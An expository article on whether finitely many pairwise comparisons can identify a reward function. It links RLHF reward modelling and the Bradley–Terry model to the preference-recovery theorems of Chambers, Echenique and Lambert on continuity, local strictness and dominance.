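# Can finitely many pairwise comparisons identify a reward function?

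## What is a reward model asked to learn from pairwise comparisons?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to measure how good the answer is. Chatbot developers need this number because their training methods work by raising a score, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a paragraph. So they fit the reward model to pairwise comparisons, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt a person picked. They then use the model's scores to train a language model or to select among its answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Christiano and colleagues with showing in 2017 that RLHF could train a system without an explicit reward function, and calls it the predominant method for aligning large language models.

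A reward model learns numerical rewards from choices between pairs, and it is not obvious how far the choices justify those numbers. Economists study a general version of this problem. In *Preference Identification* (2018), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert imagine an experimenter who shows a subject a series of pairs of alternatives, and ask what the experimenter can learn about the subject's preferences from the answers.

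### Collecting the comparisons

Most people cannot give a paragraph a meaningful score out of a hundred, but they can usually tell which of two paragraphs is better. Comparing answers is also easier than writing a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a data set of human feedback on several language models. Asked who the South African president is, the model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The person comparing them chose GPT-4's answer. The training data from this comparison consists of the prompt, the two answers and a label for the winner. It doesn't show whether the person cared about the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply.

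Labelling interfaces differ in how much detail they collect about each preference. Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties. Developers usually reduce these ratings to chosen or rejected before they fit the reward model. For Llama 2, however, Meta added a term to the training loss that required a larger gap in score where labellers had expressed a stronger preference. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it.

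"Chosen" means only that an answer is better than the one it was paired with, so both answers may be wrong or both may be excellent. A labeller can supply several comparisons at once by ranking several answers to one prompt, which gives a comparison for every pair among them. In mathematics, a developer can create comparisons without a labeller by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one.

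Suppose one person compares three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, and chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C. Scores of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C agree with all three choices, and so do scores of 100, 2 and 1.

### Fitting the scores

The usual starting point, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) sets it out, is that every answer y to every prompt x has a true reward r\*(x, y), fixed but unknown, with larger values for answers that people prefer more. The reward model r(x, y) is an attempt to estimate it. Linking rewards to choices takes a further assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone borrows it from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person chooses y over y′ is

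P(y over y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Its only input is the margin, which is the difference between the rewards of the two answers. A margin of 0 gives a probability of one half, a margin of 1 gives about 73%, and a margin of 2 gives about 88%. Under the scores (3, 2, 1), the formula predicts that the person will choose A over B about 73 times in 100. Under (100, 2, 1), the margin is 98 and the formula gives practically no chance that they will choose B. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, describes the formula as a useful approximation that worked in early systems and remained in use.

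Training runs the formula in reverse. The choices are known, and the developer looks for the scores that make them most probable. For a single comparison, in which the person chose y⁺ and rejected y⁻, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is larger when the model gives a lower probability to the answer the person chose. If the model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point higher, the loss falls to 0.31, and if it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher, the loss rises to 1.31. Training adjusts the model step by step to lower the average loss over the whole data set.

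Both (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) predict all three choices among A, B and C correctly, but the average loss is about 0.25 for the first set of scores and about 0.10 for the second. Minimising the loss therefore favours the second set. Whether we can learn anything about the person from this difference depends on whether they choose in the way Bradley and Terry assumed.

A reward model is normally a language model with a different last layer. A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA), and its last layer uses that list to predict the next word. The new layer instead combines the list into a single score, read off at the end of the answer. Because the score is a function of the text, the model can also score answers that nobody has compared, which is why developers build it. Lambert advises training on the comparisons only once,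 since a second pass tends to fit the quirks of the data set.

### Using the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N answers to a prompt and the user sees the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling also generates and scores answers, but uses the highest-scoring ones to train the language model further. Developers sometimes pool the answers to all prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones overall, so a prompt whose answers all score low may contribute nothing to the training.

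Reinforcement learning uses the scores more heavily. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this can drive the language model towards odd texts that exploit errors in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting. They maximise

(average reward of π's answers) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the language model in training, π_ref is the version from before this stage, KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving.

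For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this kind of training, collected no new human judgments. It took prompts from an existing preference data set, ignored the human labels, and used a ready-made reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to compute every reward. In such a setup, the scores entirely replace human judgment on texts that did not exist when people made their choices.

The sizes of the scores don't affect best-of-N on a single prompt, where A wins under both (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1), but they matter a good deal for reinforcement learning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact solution to the penalised objective, in which the trained model produces each answer with a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If the old model produced only A, B and C, equally often, and β is 1, then the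 scores (3, 2, 1) yield a model that answers A about 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. The scores (100, 2, 1) yield a model that in practice answers only A.

Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of training a separate reward model. DPO inserts this solution into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The reward is implicit in the language model's probabilities, and DPO still assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

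### Preferences, utilities and two kinds of information

In the terms of economics and philosophy, the two sets of scores share a preference relation but are different utility functions. A preference relation lists which alternatives are at least as good as which others, without attaching numbers. The standard definition requires it to be complete, meaning that it ranks every pair (ties allowed), and transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A utility function assigns a higher number to the better alternative and equal numbers to ties. When developers treat a reward model's output as a measure of what a person prefers, they use it as a utility function.

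Ordinal information fixes only the order of the scores, so scores of (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) for A, B and C carry the same ordinal information. Cardinal information also fixes the relative sizes of the differences. In (3, 2, 1) the difference between A and B equals the difference between B and C, while in (100, 2, 1) it is 98 times as large. The scores (30, 20, 10) have the same cardinal content as (3, 2, 1), expressed in different units.

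It may be unclear what "98 times as large" means when applied to how much somebody likes a paragraph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) recounts that Vilfredo Pareto urged social scientists to use only the order of preferences, because they could not accurately measure quantities of pleasure. Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, used gambles to give the differences a meaning. Suppose a person can choose either B for certain or a lottery between A and C. Someone whose utilities for A, B and C are (3, 2, 1) is indifferent when the lottery gives A half the time. Someone whose utilities are (100, 2, 1) is indifferent when it gives A one time in 99. Both people rank A, B and C in the same order, but they accept the lottery at very different odds. Money can also be used to measure the size of a preference. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and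 Slocum (2025) asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. In an ordinary comparison, labellers say only which answer is better.

### What data could fix, and how close they come

Statisticians distinguish identification from estimation. A quantity is identified if, under stated assumptions, only one value of it is compatible with unlimited data of a stated kind. Estimation concerns how close a finite data set comes to that value, so more data of the same kind can reduce estimation error but cannot fix a failure of identification. *A general theory of identification* (2020) traces the distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1949. In a survey with missing replies, for example, a larger sample brings in more replies but also more missing ones. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) concludes that problems of this sort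 call for better data rather than more of the same.

Suppose the person repeats the three comparisons between A, B and C a million times and always chooses the same way. If we require only that the scores agree with the choices, (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) still both fit. This is a failure of identification, because repeating the comparisons doesn't rule out either set of scores. If we add a fourth answer, D, that the person has not yet seen, its place in the order is also unknown, but a few more comparisons will determine it.

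Identification does not guarantee good estimates. *What can be estimated?* (2019) argues that a stability condition is also needed, because if the slightest uncertainty about the data can change the answer by any amount, no real data set can determine it. Too little data is the more common problem. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) studies how well choice data recover the parameters of a decision model. It reports that one design change, with the same number of choices, narrowed the confidence interval for one identifiable parameter by only about 0.8%.

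Economists also use the word "identified" in another sense, which can mislead. Decision theorists often assume that they already know a person's entire preference relation and ask whether only one utility function represents it, up to harmless changes of scale. Chambers and colleagues instead ask whether choices reveal the preference relation itself. They call a preference recovered in the limit when estimates from finite data sets converge to it as the data sets grow.

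So the question whether comparisons determine a reward function can mean at least four things:

- Do the choices identify the order? For A, B and C they do, if the person's choices reflect strict preferences. Had the person compared only A with B and A with C, the order of B and C would have stayed open.
- Do they identify the numbers? Agreement with the choices does not separate (3, 2, 1) from (100, 2, 1), so any claim to have found the numbers rests on something further, such as the Bradley–Terry assumption.
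- Do finite data approximate the order, or the numbers? Three answers make three pairs, and one person can judge them all. The possible answers to a prompt are far too many for that, and a reward model has to extend a limited set of comparisons to all of them.
- Does any single reward function fit the choices at all? If the person had chosen C over A, the three choices would form a cycle, and no assignment of numbers could agree with all of them.

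The last of these questions is easy to overlook because so much of the field's vocabulary assumes the answer is yes. For instance, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) contrasts the "proxy" reward that developers train with a "gold" reward that perfectly reflects users' preferences, which makes sense only if a gold reward exists. Yet the comparisons usually come from many people. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out that when they disagree, fitting one score to all their judgments aggregates their preferences, much as an election does. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, therefore start from the comparisons and treat the existence of underlying scores as something to establish. Training doesn't establish it, because training produces a score for every answer whether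 or not any single reward function underlies the choices.

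## Why can infinite data settle a preference when large finite data may not?

Finite data can settle a preference when a person has only finitely many alternatives to rank. Suppose someone ranks m answers to a prompt without ties and always picks the higher-ranked of any two. If we ask about every pair, the choices identify the ranking exactly, because the best answer wins all its comparisons, the second-best loses only to the best, and so on down the list.

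### Sorting a finite list

Asking about every pair of m answers takes m(m − 1)/2 questions, which is 28 for 8 answers and 499,500 for 1,000. An experimenter who picks each question after seeing the earlier replies can skip most of these. If the person chooses A over B and B over C, then by transitivity they rank A above C, and the experimenter doesn't need to ask about that pair.

The saving is limited because each reply has only two possible outcomes. Eight answers have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, but 15 replies can distinguish at most 2^15 = 32,768, so any method needs at least 16 in the worst case. In general, ranking m answers takes at least log₂(m!) questions in the worst case, rounded up. Stober and Weiß (2022) note in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* that this bound is exact for lists of up to 11 items, so 16 questions are enough for 8 answers. For longer lists it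 can be slightly too low. The bound for 16 items is 45, but Stober and Weiß proved by exhaustive computer search that the minimum is 46, which disproved the computer scientist Donald Knuth's conjecture that 45 would be enough. For 1,000 answers the bound is about 8,530, and merge sort, a standard method, needs at most 8,977.

These savings disappear if the experimenter has to choose all the questions in advance. If the list leaves out a pair of answers that are neighbours in the person's order, no chain of other choices shows which of the two is better. Without other information about the person's preferences, a fixed list must therefore contain every pair to be guaranteed to work.

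Prior knowledge about the person can reduce the number much further. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who have an ideal point somewhere in a space and prefer whichever alternative is closer to it. The experimenter knows where the alternatives are but not where the ideal is. Suppose 1,000 answers differ only in length, and the person has an ideal length. Their choice between two answers shows which side of the midpoint between the two lengths their ideal falls on. If the midpoints of the 499,500 pairs are all different, they cut the scale into 499,501 segments, each corresponding to one possible order of the answers. The experimenter can find the right segment by repeatedly halving the remaining segments, which takes at most 19 questions.

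Assuming a shape for the preference therefore saves more than 8,500 questions. With d dimensions instead of one, Jamieson and Nowak's method needs a number of questions proportional to d log m on average. They still have to choose the questions as they go, because randomly chosen questions would need to cover almost all the pairs even under this assumption.

### From a long list to an infinite one

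A prompt has too many possible answers to sort. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word-pieces, there are more than 10^450 texts that are 100 pieces long. If nothing links one text to another, a text that has never appeared in a comparison could stand anywhere in the order. The set of possible answers is finite, but an infinite set is a reasonable model of it, and economists need infinite sets anyway for things that vary continuously, such as probabilities or quantities of goods.

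Suppose that the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1 and that a person always prefers the larger number. An experimenter who doesn't know this has to infer it from the person's choices. The experimenter can't ask about every number in the interval, but the fractions between 0 and 1 are a promising substitute. They are countable, meaning that we can put them in a sequence that reaches each one after finitely many steps. They are also dense, meaning that there are fractions as close as we like to every number in the interval. The pairs of fractions are countable too, so the experimenter can work through them in sequence and will eventually reach any given pair.

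In *Preference Identification*, Chambers and colleagues distinguish three kinds of data that an experimenter might have:

- The whole preference, which covers every pair of alternatives.
- The preference on a countable dense set, which in our example means the person's ranking of all the fractions. They call this "limiting data".
- The choices from the first k pairs in the sequence, where k may be as large as we like but is finite.

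One might expect a very long finite record to be nearly as good as limiting data. Without further assumptions, it isn't.

### What a dense set of choices settles

Infinite data are enough to settle a preference if it is continuous. Continuity means that if x is strictly better than y, then everything close enough to x is strictly better than everything close enough to y, so the preference cannot suddenly reverse at a single point.

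Suppose we know how the person ranks all the fractions and want to compare 0.7 with 1/√2, which is about 0.7071 and is not a fraction. Fractions such as 0.707 and 0.7071 get closer and closer to 1/√2, and the person ranks all of them above 0.701. By continuity, 1/√2 must be at least as good as 0.701. The person also ranks 0.701 strictly above 0.7, so by transitivity 1/√2 is strictly better than 0.7, even though we never asked the person to compare the two.

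Chambers and colleagues show the general result that if two continuous preferences agree on a dense subset of a connected set of alternatives, they are the same preference. A connected set is, roughly, one that is in one piece. To prove this result, they assume that the two preferences differ somewhere and derive a contradiction.

First, suppose that x is strictly better than y under one preference and strictly worse under the other. By continuity, the same conflict holds for all pairs close enough to x and y. Some of those pairs lie in the dense set, where the two preferences agree, so this is impossible.

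The only other possibility is that the first preference ranks x strictly above y and the second ties them. Because the set is in one piece, the first preference must rank some alternatives strictly between x and y, enough that the dense set contains two of them, w and z, with w strictly above z. We have just seen that the second preference can't reverse any of these rankings, so if it ties x with y, it must also tie w with z. The two preferences then disagree about a pair in the dense set, which contradicts the assumption.

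The second half of the proof fails if the set has a gap. Chambers and colleagues give the example of two separate intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. Suppose we know the person prefers the larger number in every comparison that doesn't involve an endpoint. We can conclude that 2 is at least as good as 1, but not that it is strictly better. Under the utility function u(x) = x, 2 is better. If we subtract 1 from the utility of everything in the upper interval, 1 and 2 are tied, and no other comparison changes. Both utility functions are continuous, and the set has no numbers between 1 and 2 that we could use to tell the functions apart.

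Texts are a harder case than two intervals, because each text is separate from every other. The theorem helps with texts only if we first specify which texts count as close to each other and assume that people's preferences respect that closeness.

In theory, an experimenter can collect limiting data from a single choice, using a procedure that Chambers and colleagues attribute to the economist Maurice Allais. The subject announces in advance what they would choose from every pair in the sequence. The experimenter then draws one pair at random, with probability 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on, and gives the subject whatever they announced for that pair. Since any pair might be drawn, the subject has a reason to be honest about all of them. In practice, though, nobody can announce infinitely many choices one at a time. The subject would have to state a rule,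 and if they could state the rule for their own preferences, the experiment would hardly be necessary.

### A wrong preference that always fits

Experiments produce finite data. A natural approach is to find a continuous preference that agrees with all the choices so far and update it as more come in. In Proposition 1 of *Preference Identification*, Chambers and colleagues show that this approach can fail when the choices are generated by any continuous preference over an interval, or over a box in several dimensions. For each k, a continuous preference that fits the first k choices perfectly can be chosen so that the sequence of these preferences converges to total indifference, in which every alternative is as good as every other.

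The preferences in the proposition reproduce every strict choice as a strict ranking and every tie as a tie. The proposition therefore doesn't depend on reading "chosen" as only "at least as good", which would make total indifference compatible with any choices.

A simpler example shows how a preference can fit all the data and still be wrong. It comes from Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*. (This is the same paper under its final title: it first circulated in 2017, and *Econometrica* published it in 2021.) The alternatives are again the numbers from 0 to 1 and the person prefers larger numbers, so 0 is the worst alternative and 1 the best. Every number except 0 may appear in the questions. For each whole number k from 2 upwards, define a utility function u_k that falls in a straight line from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1/k, then rises in a straight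 line back to 1 at x = 1:

u_k(x) = 1 − kx for x ≤ 1/k, and u_k(x) = (kx − 1)/(k − 1) for x > 1/k.

Each u_k is continuous but wrongly ties 0, the worst alternative, with the best. Still, for any finite number of choices, some u_k fits the data. After n choices, the person has seen at most 2n different numbers, so there is a smallest one, and it is greater than 0. Suppose it is 0.04. The low point of u₂₅ is at exactly 0.04. Every number the person has seen is then on the rising part, where larger numbers have higher utility, so u₂₅ agrees with all n choices.

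Suppose the next question offers 0.01 or 0.5, and the person chooses 0.5. This refutes u₂₅, which gives 0.01 a utility of 0.75 and 0.5 a utility of 0.48. But u₁₀₀ has its low point at 0.01 and fits the new choice and all the old ones. The table gives the utility of several numbers as k increases.

| x | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₂₅(x) | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1 |
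| u₁₀₀(x) | 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1 |
| u₁₀₀₀(x) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |

As k grows, u_k(x) approaches x for every x above 0, and x is a correct utility function for this person. But u_k(0) stays at 1 however large k gets. More data correct each mistake about the numbers the person has seen, but not the mistake about 0.

Chambers and colleagues use a standard definition of convergence, under which the limit ranks x at least as good as y if the later preferences rank alternatives ever closer to x at least as good as alternatives ever closer to y. Between 0 and 1/k, u_k takes every value from 1 down to 0. So for any y, u_k ranks some numbers very near 0 at least as high as y, and others at least as low. The limit therefore wrongly ties 0, the person's worst alternative, with every other alternative. It still correctly ranks 0.9 above 0.1, but because it ties both of them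 with 0, it isn't transitive.

Infinite data would rule this out. If we know that the person ranks every fraction between 0 and 0.1 below 0.1, continuity forces 0 to be no better than 0.1. With finite data, we know this only for the fractions that have come up so far, and a continuous function can climb arbitrarily steeply in the gap between 0 and the smallest of them. Any finite record therefore fits infinitely many of the functions u_k, but the complete infinite record excludes them all, because for each u_k it includes a comparison between two numbers on the part where u_k falls.

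### From one mistake to total indifference

Asking about 0 would fix this example, but the same trick works at any number the experimenter never asks about. Such numbers always exist, because a sequence of questions can cover only countably many alternatives and the interval contains uncountably many. If the questions involve only rational numbers, for instance, we can put the narrow spike at 1/√2 instead.

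We can also put spikes everywhere at once, which is how Proposition 1 works. In *Supplement to "Recovering Preferences from Finite Data"*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021) construct such a utility function on the interval from 0 to 1. They give the numbers that appeared in the experiment utilities between −1/2 and 1/2, matching the person's ranking. Between each two neighbouring numbers, they set the utility to +1 a third of the way across and −1 two thirds of the way across, and join all the points with straight lines.

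Suppose the person has compared 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 and always chosen the larger. Utilities of −1/2, 0 and 1/2 fit these choices. The construction adds peaks of +1 at 1/3 and 7/12, and troughs of −1 at 5/12 and 2/3. The resulting preference agrees with all three choices, but it ranks 1/3 above both 2/3 and 3/4. If we ask the person to compare 1/3 with 2/3, they will choose 2/3, and we have to discard this function. But a new function, with more peaks and troughs in smaller gaps, will fit all four choices.

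As the questions fill the interval, peaks and troughs appear near every number. For any x and y, the fitted preference therefore ranks a peak near x above a trough near y, and a peak near y above a trough near x. Both rankings hold in the limit, so x and y are tied. The result would be the same for a person who preferred smaller numbers, or numbers near the middle, so the limit contains no information about the person whose choices went into it.

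Proposition 1 shows only that fitted preferences *can* behave this way, and few analysts would choose such a jagged function. If we had drawn straight lines between the utilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, we would have got a sensible answer. But the straight lines and the zigzag both fit the choices perfectly, so when we prefer the straight lines, we are relying on a belief about what people's preferences are like. That belief may well be good, but the fit can't justify it.

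On an infinite domain, no finite number of choices fixes the order if we assume only continuity and transitivity. Adding more choices doesn't guarantee that a preference that fits them is even approximately right. *Exact inference from finite market data* (2021) examines what we would need to know about a preference beforehand for finitely many observations to determine it exactly. It studies purchases and market prices, where finitely many observations can be enough to identify what individuals would demand. In the example on the interval, knowing that the person always prefers larger numbers would rule out every u_k and every zigzag, but it would also settle the whole order before the person made any choices. A useful assumption would be weaker, excluding functions like these but still leaving something for the choices to determine.

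## What assumptions let finite choices approximate the true preference?

Suppose the alternatives are baskets of coffee and bread, and we assume only that a person prefers a basket with more of both. This rules out the zigzags of the last section, which would rank some baskets above others that contain more of both goods. It leaves open how much bread the person would give up for a kilo of coffee, so we can still learn from their choices. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers and colleagues prove that assumptions of roughly this strength are enough for finite choices to approximate the true preference.

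### The theorem and its premises

Their Theorem 1 concerns an experimenter who begins with a class of preferences that she considers possible. At each stage she picks any member of the class that fits the choices so far. The theorem has three premises:

1. The space of alternatives is locally compact, separable and completely metrizable. Roughly, it has a notion of distance, no missing points, a countable dense subset, and not too much room around any point. Baskets of goods qualify, and so do lotteries over a fixed list of prizes. Infinite-dimensional vector spaces don't.
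2. The class is a closed set of locally strict preferences (both terms are explained below).
3. The experiment is exhaustive. The alternatives it uses are dense in the space, and any two of them eventually appear together in a question.

If some preference in the class fits the person's choices at every stage, the experimenter's picks converge to a single preference in the class, and any other picks that fit the choices would have converged to the same one. If the person chooses according to a preference in the class, the picks converge to that preference.

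The third premise excludes two kinds of experiment. In the first, no basket has between 2 and 3 kilos of coffee, so the choices don't show how the person ranks such baskets. In the second, every basket is compared only with the same standard basket. Those choices show which baskets the person considers better or worse than the standard, but not how the person ranks two baskets that are both better.

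A preference is locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are alternatives as close as we like to x and y that it ranks strictly in the same direction. Ties are allowed if a small change can break them. The economists Border and Segal introduced this condition in 1994, and it excludes thick regions of indifference. For example, two people might be choosing between numbers from 0 to 1. One always prefers the larger number. The other does too, except that they are indifferent between numbers from 0.4 to 0.6, where they happen to choose the larger one anyway. The two make the same choice in every possible question, so no choice data could distinguish them. Local strictness rules out the second person's preference.

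Local strictness also settles the example of the two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, where the choices left open whether 2 was better than 1 or tied with it. If they were tied, 1 would be at least as good as 2, so local strictness would require some point near 1 to be strictly better than some point near 2. No such pair exists, because everything near 1 is at most as good as 1 and everything near 2 is at least as good as 2. The assumption therefore rules out the tie, which the choices could not do, and leaves only the preference that ranks 2 above 1.

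Local strictness doesn't exclude the zigzags, because a zigzag is never flat. To exclude them, the class must also be closed, meaning it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The zigzags converge to total indifference, which isn't locally strict, so a closed class of locally strict preferences can't contain such a sequence. In their *Supplement*, Chambers and colleagues point out that closedness matters only for estimation. A complete infinite record from an exhaustive experiment singles out one locally strict preference whether or not the class is closed.

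One way to get a closed class is to limit how steep the utility functions can be. For instance, Chambers and colleagues consider utility functions in which an extra unit of any good adds at least a and at most b to utility, for fixed positive numbers a and b. The lower limit prevents flat regions, and the upper limit prevents sudden jumps.

### What it means for preferences to converge

We can draw a preference over the numbers from 0 to 1 on a square, with x running across and y running up, by colouring each point (x, y) where x is at least as good as y. For a person who prefers larger numbers, the coloured region is the triangle on and below the diagonal. The distance between two preferences is the largest distance from a coloured point in either picture to the nearest coloured point in the other. A sequence of preferences converges to a given preference if its distance from that preference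 shrinks to zero, which is called closed convergence.

Suppose the person prefers larger numbers, but we estimate that they prefer numbers closer to 0.9. The estimate wrongly ties 0.8 with 1, so its picture includes the point (0.8, 1). The nearest point in the true picture is (0.9, 0.9), about 0.14 away, and no other gap is larger. If we move the estimated ideal to 0.99, this distance falls to 0.014. In contrast, every misleading function u_k from the last section ties 0 with 1, so its picture includes the corner (0, 1), which is 0.71 from the true triangle however large k becomes.

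Closed convergence also means that if the limit ranks x strictly above y, then from some stage on, the estimates rank everything close enough to x strictly above everything close enough to y. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering utility*, describe this as the requirement that people with similar preferences choose similarly, and argue that we couldn't learn from finite data without it. Closed convergence doesn't guarantee that an estimate is right about near-ties. In the example, the estimate with its ideal at 0.99 still ranks 0.99 above 1.

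### Why only one preference survives

In this theorem, a preference fits a choice of x over y if it ranks x at least as good as y. Chambers and colleagues call this weak rationalisation. They use it because an experimenter who lets people take only one alternative can't tell whether they would have been equally happy with the other. A preference that is indifferent between all alternatives therefore fits every possible record of choices, and *Preference Identification* calls it "rather surprising" that the estimates converge at all.

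Preferences that fit the observed choices converge to the true preference because a choice of x over y rules out every preference that ranks y strictly above x. Lemma 1 of the 2021 paper shows that this is enough, since two locally strict preferences that both fit every choice in an exhaustive experiment must be the same.

To prove it, suppose that preferences A and B differ. Then for some x and y, A ranks x at least as good as y, while B ranks y strictly above x. Because A is locally strict, we can move x and y slightly so that A ranks x strictly above y. If the move is small enough, B still ranks y strictly above x, by continuity. Also by continuity, A and B strictly disagree in the same way about every pair close enough to this one. The alternatives in the experiment are dense, so they include such a pair, with a near x and b near y, and the experimenter eventually asks about it. If the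 person chooses a, the choice refutes B, and if they choose b, it refutes A.

For example, suppose candidate preference A ranks larger numbers higher and candidate preference B ranks numbers closer to 0.9 higher. Asking the person to choose between 0.93 and 0.99 separates them, since A ranks 0.99 first and B ranks 0.93 first. If the person is indifferent between the two numbers and picks one at random, the choice still eliminates A or B.

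By Lemma 1, at most one preference fits the whole infinite record. The proof of Theorem 1 extends this to large finite records using the set of preferences in the class that fit the first n choices. This set can only shrink as n grows. It is also closed, because if every preference in a convergent sequence ranks x at least as good as y, so does the limit. (Strict rankings can become ties in the limit, so it helps to read choices as weak rankings.) Under the first premise, the space of all continuous relations is compact, meaning that every sequence in it has a convergent subsequence. A shrinking sequence of non-empty closed sets in a compact space has at least one member in common. By Lemma 1 there is only one common member, and the sets converge to it as n grows.

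If the class isn't closed, this last step can fail, because the preferences that fit the choices may converge to something outside the class, as the zigzags do.

### A known direction of improvement

The premise about the class is hard to check directly. But in many economic settings, everyone agrees that some alternatives are better than others, and this agreement can provide what the theorem requires. *Recovering utility* describes such an objective direction of improvement as the key to its results. Its main examples are bets that pay different amounts in different circumstances. If one bet pays more than another whatever happens, a person should prefer it.

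For baskets, the corresponding rule is that more of every good is better. Suppose a person chooses 3 kilos of coffee and 3 loaves over 5 kilos and 1 loaf. If their preference is transitive, they must prefer any basket with more than 3 of each to any basket with less than 5 kilos and less than 1 loaf. So they prefer (3.1, 3.1) to (4.9, 0.9), although neither basket has more of both goods and nobody asked about this pair. Each choice settles a whole region of comparisons in this way. As the questions become denser, every strict preference the person has eventually falls inside such a region, and a fitted preference can't reverse it by putting a peak or a trough between the baskets in the questions.

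Chambers and colleagues state the general conditions in the 2021 paper. They start from a dominance relation, the set of comparisons that everyone agrees on, which must meet two requirements. First, it must be open, meaning that if x dominates y, everything close enough to x dominates everything close enough to y. "More of every good" is open. "More of one good and no less of the others" isn't, because (2, 1) would dominate (1, 1) but (2, 0.99) would not. Second, every alternative must have others arbitrarily close to it that dominate it, and others that it dominates. If both hold, the preferences that respect the dominance relation and satisfy a mild form of transitivity form a closed class of locally strict preferences, so Theorem 1 applies.

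The class of preferences can safely be broader than the theory that interests the experimenter. If she suspects that people discount future consumption exponentially, she can assume only that they prefer more to less. The estimates will still converge to an exponential preference if she is right, and if she is wrong she will find out because they converge to a different kind.

In some settings, people do not agree on which outcomes are better. *Preference Identification* gives the example of lotteries over places at different schools. Monotonicity would require all families to rank the schools in the same order, which is unreasonable.

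### Refuted or pinned down

So far we have mostly assumed that the person has a preference in the class. Theorem 10 of *Preference Identification* drops this assumption and applies to any sequence of choices. The class here consists of continuous preferences that respect a suitable dominance relation. Either no preference in the class fits the choices after some finite number of them, or the set of preferences that fit keeps shrinking, with the distance between any two of them approaching zero.

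The first possibility can arise from just two choices. Suppose the person chooses (3, 1) over (1.5, 3), and then (1, 2.5) over (4, 2). No transitive preference for more of both goods fits these choices. It would have to rank (3, 1) above itself, because (1.5, 3) has more of both goods than (1, 2.5), and (4, 2) has more of both than (3, 1).

If some preference in the class fits the choices at every stage, Chambers and colleagues argue that we can treat the limit as the person's preference, even if we doubt that people have complete rankings in their heads, because the choices are the same as if the limit had guided them. But a class that fits a million choices may fail to fit the next one, and the theorem by itself doesn't bound the size of the set of preferences that still fit at that point.

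### Transitivity is a separate assumption

In the 2021 paper, a preference only has to be complete and continuous, so Theorem 1 covers preferences that are not transitive. For example, a person choosing among the points on a clock face might prefer one point to another if it is less than six hours ahead. They would then prefer 4 to 12, 8 to 4, and 12 to 8. This preference is continuous and locally strict, and the class that contains only it and its mirror image is closed. We can tell the two apart from choices, but no utility function represents either.

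Chambers and colleagues explain that monotonicity alone usually isn't enough for local strictness, so some transitivity is needed too. The 2018 paper states that its theorem on monotone preferences doesn't require transitivity, but the 2021 version adds the mild form mentioned above, named after the economist Birgit Grodal. It requires that if x is at least as good as y, y is strictly better than z, and z is at least as good as w, then x is at least as good as w.

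Even if every estimate is fully transitive, the limit may not be. In an example of Grodal's, the estimates' indifference curves get closer and closer together around one basket that never appears in a question. In the limit they meet there, so the basket is tied with others that are not tied with one another. Only ties can fail to be transitive in this way, because strict preferences remain transitive in the limit. Bounds on steepness, like a and b above, prevent the problem.

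For a reward model, this means the theorem can't establish that a reward function exists. A developer who restricts the class to preferences with a reward function has assumed that one exists, and only a refutation would show that the assumption was wrong.

### Do texts meet the premises?

Chambers and colleagues don't apply their theorem to text, so what follows is reasoning from the theorem and not one of their results.

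If we treat texts as isolated from one another, no preference over them is locally strict. Any text x is at least as good as itself, so local strictness requires a strictly ranked pair near the pair (x, x). The only pair near enough is (x, x) itself, and no text is strictly better than itself. The second premise therefore excludes every preference over these texts, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

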